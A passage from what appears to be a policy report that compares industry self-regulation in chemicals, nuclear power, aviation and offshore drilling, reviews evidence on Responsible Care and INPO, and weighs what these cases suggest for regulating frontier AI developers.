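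Guidance would be easy to arrange, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission already helps lead the task force that meets the signatories. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, and the subscribers who sued in September could sue again. States can sometimes shield companies from antitrust law, but only if they clearly adopt the restraint as their own policy and actively supervise it. A pact checked only by private verifiers would not qualify. Congress could remove the risk by authorising joint restraint under public supervision. It could also set the same limits for every developer by law, so the companies would not need to agree with one another.

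## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and aircraft

AI developers began making formal safety promises little more than three years ago. Other dangerous industries have regulated themselves for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the results. American chemical companies and nuclear power companies each set up a scheme after a disaster, and the nuclear scheme seems to have worked much better. In aircraft manufacturing, a government regulator lets manufacturers' engineers do part of its job.

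### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt the reputation of every chemical company because most Americans, according to polls, did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

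The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

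#### Whether members cut pollution faster

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

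They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A spill of arsenic calls for emergency action at one pound and a spill of isopropyl alcohol at 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and compared the prediction with the emissions the facility had reported.

King and Lenox found that members polluted more than similar non-members, and found no evidence that members were cutting pollution faster. Members improved more slowly in one statistical model, but the gap was not statistically significant in another that removed fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

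The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, however, companies outside the trade association began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. Without that comparison, the association could have wrongly cited the overall fall as proof of success.

Companies choose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. If the companies with the worst pollution problems join to get help, members will look bad even if the programme works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana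 plant into the programme too. But that pressure would not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly three and a half years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the earlier version, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of its calculations. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

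King and Lenox suggested that a safety programme could make things worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Membership can make good and bad companies look alike, so campaigners and regulators have more trouble identifying the worst. A heavy polluter can then benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean up.

#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

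One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas extra emissions cost it little and few people notice them. If so, a voluntary code works best where companies already have their own reasons to be careful, and worst where most of the harm falls on others.

#### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

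*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either.

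A likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, not its level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of the emissions study). A company needed procedures for setting goals and checking progress, but it still chose the goals. (Illinois's audits of AI developers will have a similar limit.) Also, by 2002 government rules already required 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to improve.

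Despite these results, certification may work in some cases. The draft cites two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that Responsible Care used as a model, cut pollution more than other plants. However, those plants had sought certification voluntarily, while Responsible Care required its members to get it.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that auditors examine nearly 1,200 member facilities, and that emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen 45% since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose 14%. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much Responsible Care contributed to these changes.

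### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They had a strong reason to do so, because other fuels can generate electricity and a bad accident at one plant might lead the public to demand the closure of all of them. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", one chief executive told his colleagues in a speech quoted in *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main book on the institute.

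#### Inspections and grades

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, an official inquiry into the 2010 spill, examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. Its 2011 report described an organisation with about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, funded by nuclear plant owners. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

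Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry but could not come from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they watched staff at work and in simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two.

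INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

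INPO used to send its inspection reports to the whole industry. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes Rees's finding that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" in these reports because the chief executives worried about what such documents might do to them. INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said discussions became more candid. This secrecy prevents the public from seeing which plants are badly run, but INPO does notify the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when it finds serious problems.

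#### Money and the regulator

Plant owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure each other against damage to their own plants through a mutual company, which looks at INPO's grades and charges well-run plants less. No owner had left INPO by 2011. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC does. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted for years despite repeated inspections and a stern letter from INPO's president. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's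 top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

Peer pressure alone had failed at Peach Bottom, but it worked once the plant could not reopen without the regulator's consent. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry, which had a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they borrowed from Rees.

#### How much INPO achieved

American nuclear plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Taylor and Wolak also report that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been least reliable. We would expect this pattern if INPO concentrated on the worst performers.

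But the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident. Ownership passed to fewer, more experienced companies, and new pricing rules rewarded plants for running reliably. Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so its members cannot be compared with non-members. The evidence that INPO improved safety is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, though people who know the nuclear industry largely agree that INPO made plants safer.

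Critics thought the NRC relied too much on INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC chief, who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

That worry is becoming more urgent. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair calling INPO's checks "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several start-ups said it was too early to commit or did not answer. Most are years from generating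 power, and some may join later. But if the NRC cuts inspections because of INPO and new companies don't join, those companies could get less oversight from both.

### Aircraft: when the regulator depends on the company

No new airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Requiring permission before release is the strictest kind of oversight. But the FAA relies heavily on engineers who work for manufacturers, such as Boeing, or as consultants. The manufacturer pays these engineers, who can approve technical data on the FAA's behalf or recommend that the FAA approve it.

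In 2011 the National Commission praised this arrangement as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. Between 1955 and 1991, flights grew at least tenfold while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five. Boeing had its own reason to help make flying safer, since only one in five Americans was willing to fly in the 1950s.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress investigated how the FAA had certified the aircraft, and changed the law on certification in 2020. The FAA had always had the power to refuse to certify an aircraft, but a regulator can use that power well only if it learns about the problems, and an engineer who reports a problem may delay their own employer's product.

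#### The same weakness in offshore drilling

The National Commission found a similar dependence in offshore oil, the industry it was investigating. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and main lobbyist, wrote safety standards that the government adopted as regulations. An industry representative told the Commission that the Institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

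When BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and they did not require a basic pressure test of whether the well was sealed. For years the association had fought a proposal to make every company show that it had a complete system for managing safety.

From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Some of the gap might be due to differences in the work, but much less of it is due to differences between companies, which suggests that each region's rules and working habits contributed. By then, Britain had required companies to make a detailed safety case for almost two decades.

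The inquiry recommended that the oil industry set up a body like INPO, separate from the trade association, but warned against using it to replace government regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

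An organisation can use its own experts without leaving the decision to people under pressure to deliver. In the US Navy's submarine programme, the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical office has approved, and a third office enforces the safety rules. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to noncombat causes. It introduced this system in 1963, and by 2011 it had not lost a submarine certified under it.

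### What made self-regulation work

The table compares Responsible Care in its first decade with INPO.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes; the public blamed the whole industry | Yes; one accident could close every plant |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams from INPO and other companies, plus the regulator's own inspectors |
| What inspectors looked at | Progress in adopting management practices | Management, staff and the plant's actual performance |
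| Sanctions | Gentle pressure from other members | Embarrassment, higher premiums, lost jobs |
| Expulsion | Possible, but never used | Leaving would put insurance at risk |
| Threat of regulation | No regulator enforced the codes | The NRC could shut a plant |

The chemical and nuclear industries both had a shared reputation to protect, so this cannot explain the difference between them. A shared reputation better explains why companies start a programme than why they keep to it. King and Lenox pointed out that a chemical company's pollution hurts other companies only if people find out, so a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its behaviour. Nuclear companies can also protect themselves this way, but only until a reactor melts down.

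Outside certification made little measurable difference to Responsible Care, so independent inspection was not enough either. INPO's inspectors assessed how well a plant ran, and a bad result had consequences. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who must have enough independence and knowledge to judge companies and act against them. The FAA and the offshore regulator were outsiders with legal powers, but they depended on the industries they regulated for much of their information.

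King later reached a similar view. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists what successful programmes share: pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation, clear and impartial checks, and a way to change the rules as the programme grows. But all this evidence comes from a handful of programmes, and INPO had nearly every advantage at once, so nobody knows which ones it needed.

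### How far AI resembles these industries

Several writers on AI policy have drawn lessons from these industries. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI safety by drawing on companies' expertise. They address most of their recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. The research organisation RAND studied security rules in industries including nuclear power and chemicals. It doubts that self-regulation is adequate where companies compete and take inconsistent approaches, but warns that overly strict rules could harm small firms.

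*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. Thomas wants Congress to make every frontier developer join an industry body that could fine companies and suspend models, under a government agency that could overrule it. His main model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers in this way, but he also discusses INPO. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA.

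AI companies, like nuclear operators, know much that the government doesn't. Thomas argues that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries and borrow staff from developers, as INPO does. The two industries also have similarly few companies. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. A small membership would make each company easier to watch, but Thomas admits that it would also concentrate power. He would add independent directors to the board. INPO's founders also considered outside directors, but chose industry executives because they thought the companies would not accept anyone else's authority.

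The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on competition. When INPO began, government agencies set the prices nuclear companies could charge, so a company gained little by cutting corners or outcompeting others. AI developers face the competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Thomas therefore wants membership to be compulsory, so that developers could not leave to escape a costly rule. The law would also protect them from antitrust claims when they agreed on one.

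Insurance would probably put less pressure on AI developers as well. INPO's grades affect the price of insuring a company's own plant, which has a known value, but harm to other people is much harder to insure. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and the government has to provide a further layer. He adds that insurers have struggled to judge even ordinary cybersecurity, because the data are secret and soon out of date.

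Safety is also easier to measure at a nuclear plant than in an AI model. INPO can count emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation, and it inspects a small number of known reactor designs. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison of AI with four older industries, describes AI risk management as young and discusses what it could borrow from nuclear energy and aviation. Inspectors of AI developers can adopt INPO's procedures, but there is not yet an agreed measure of whether a model is safe. If they only check that each company has the right procedures, they risk repeating what happened when Responsible Care brought in auditors.

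AI also changes much faster than a nuclear plant. Thomas points out that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Under the FINRA model, an industry body can make small changes immediately, and the supervising agency has 60 days to reverse them. An industry body for AI could update its tests the same way. But the agency would need its own experts to notice within 60 days that a new test was too easy. Without them, it would depend on the developers much as the FAA depends on Boeing.
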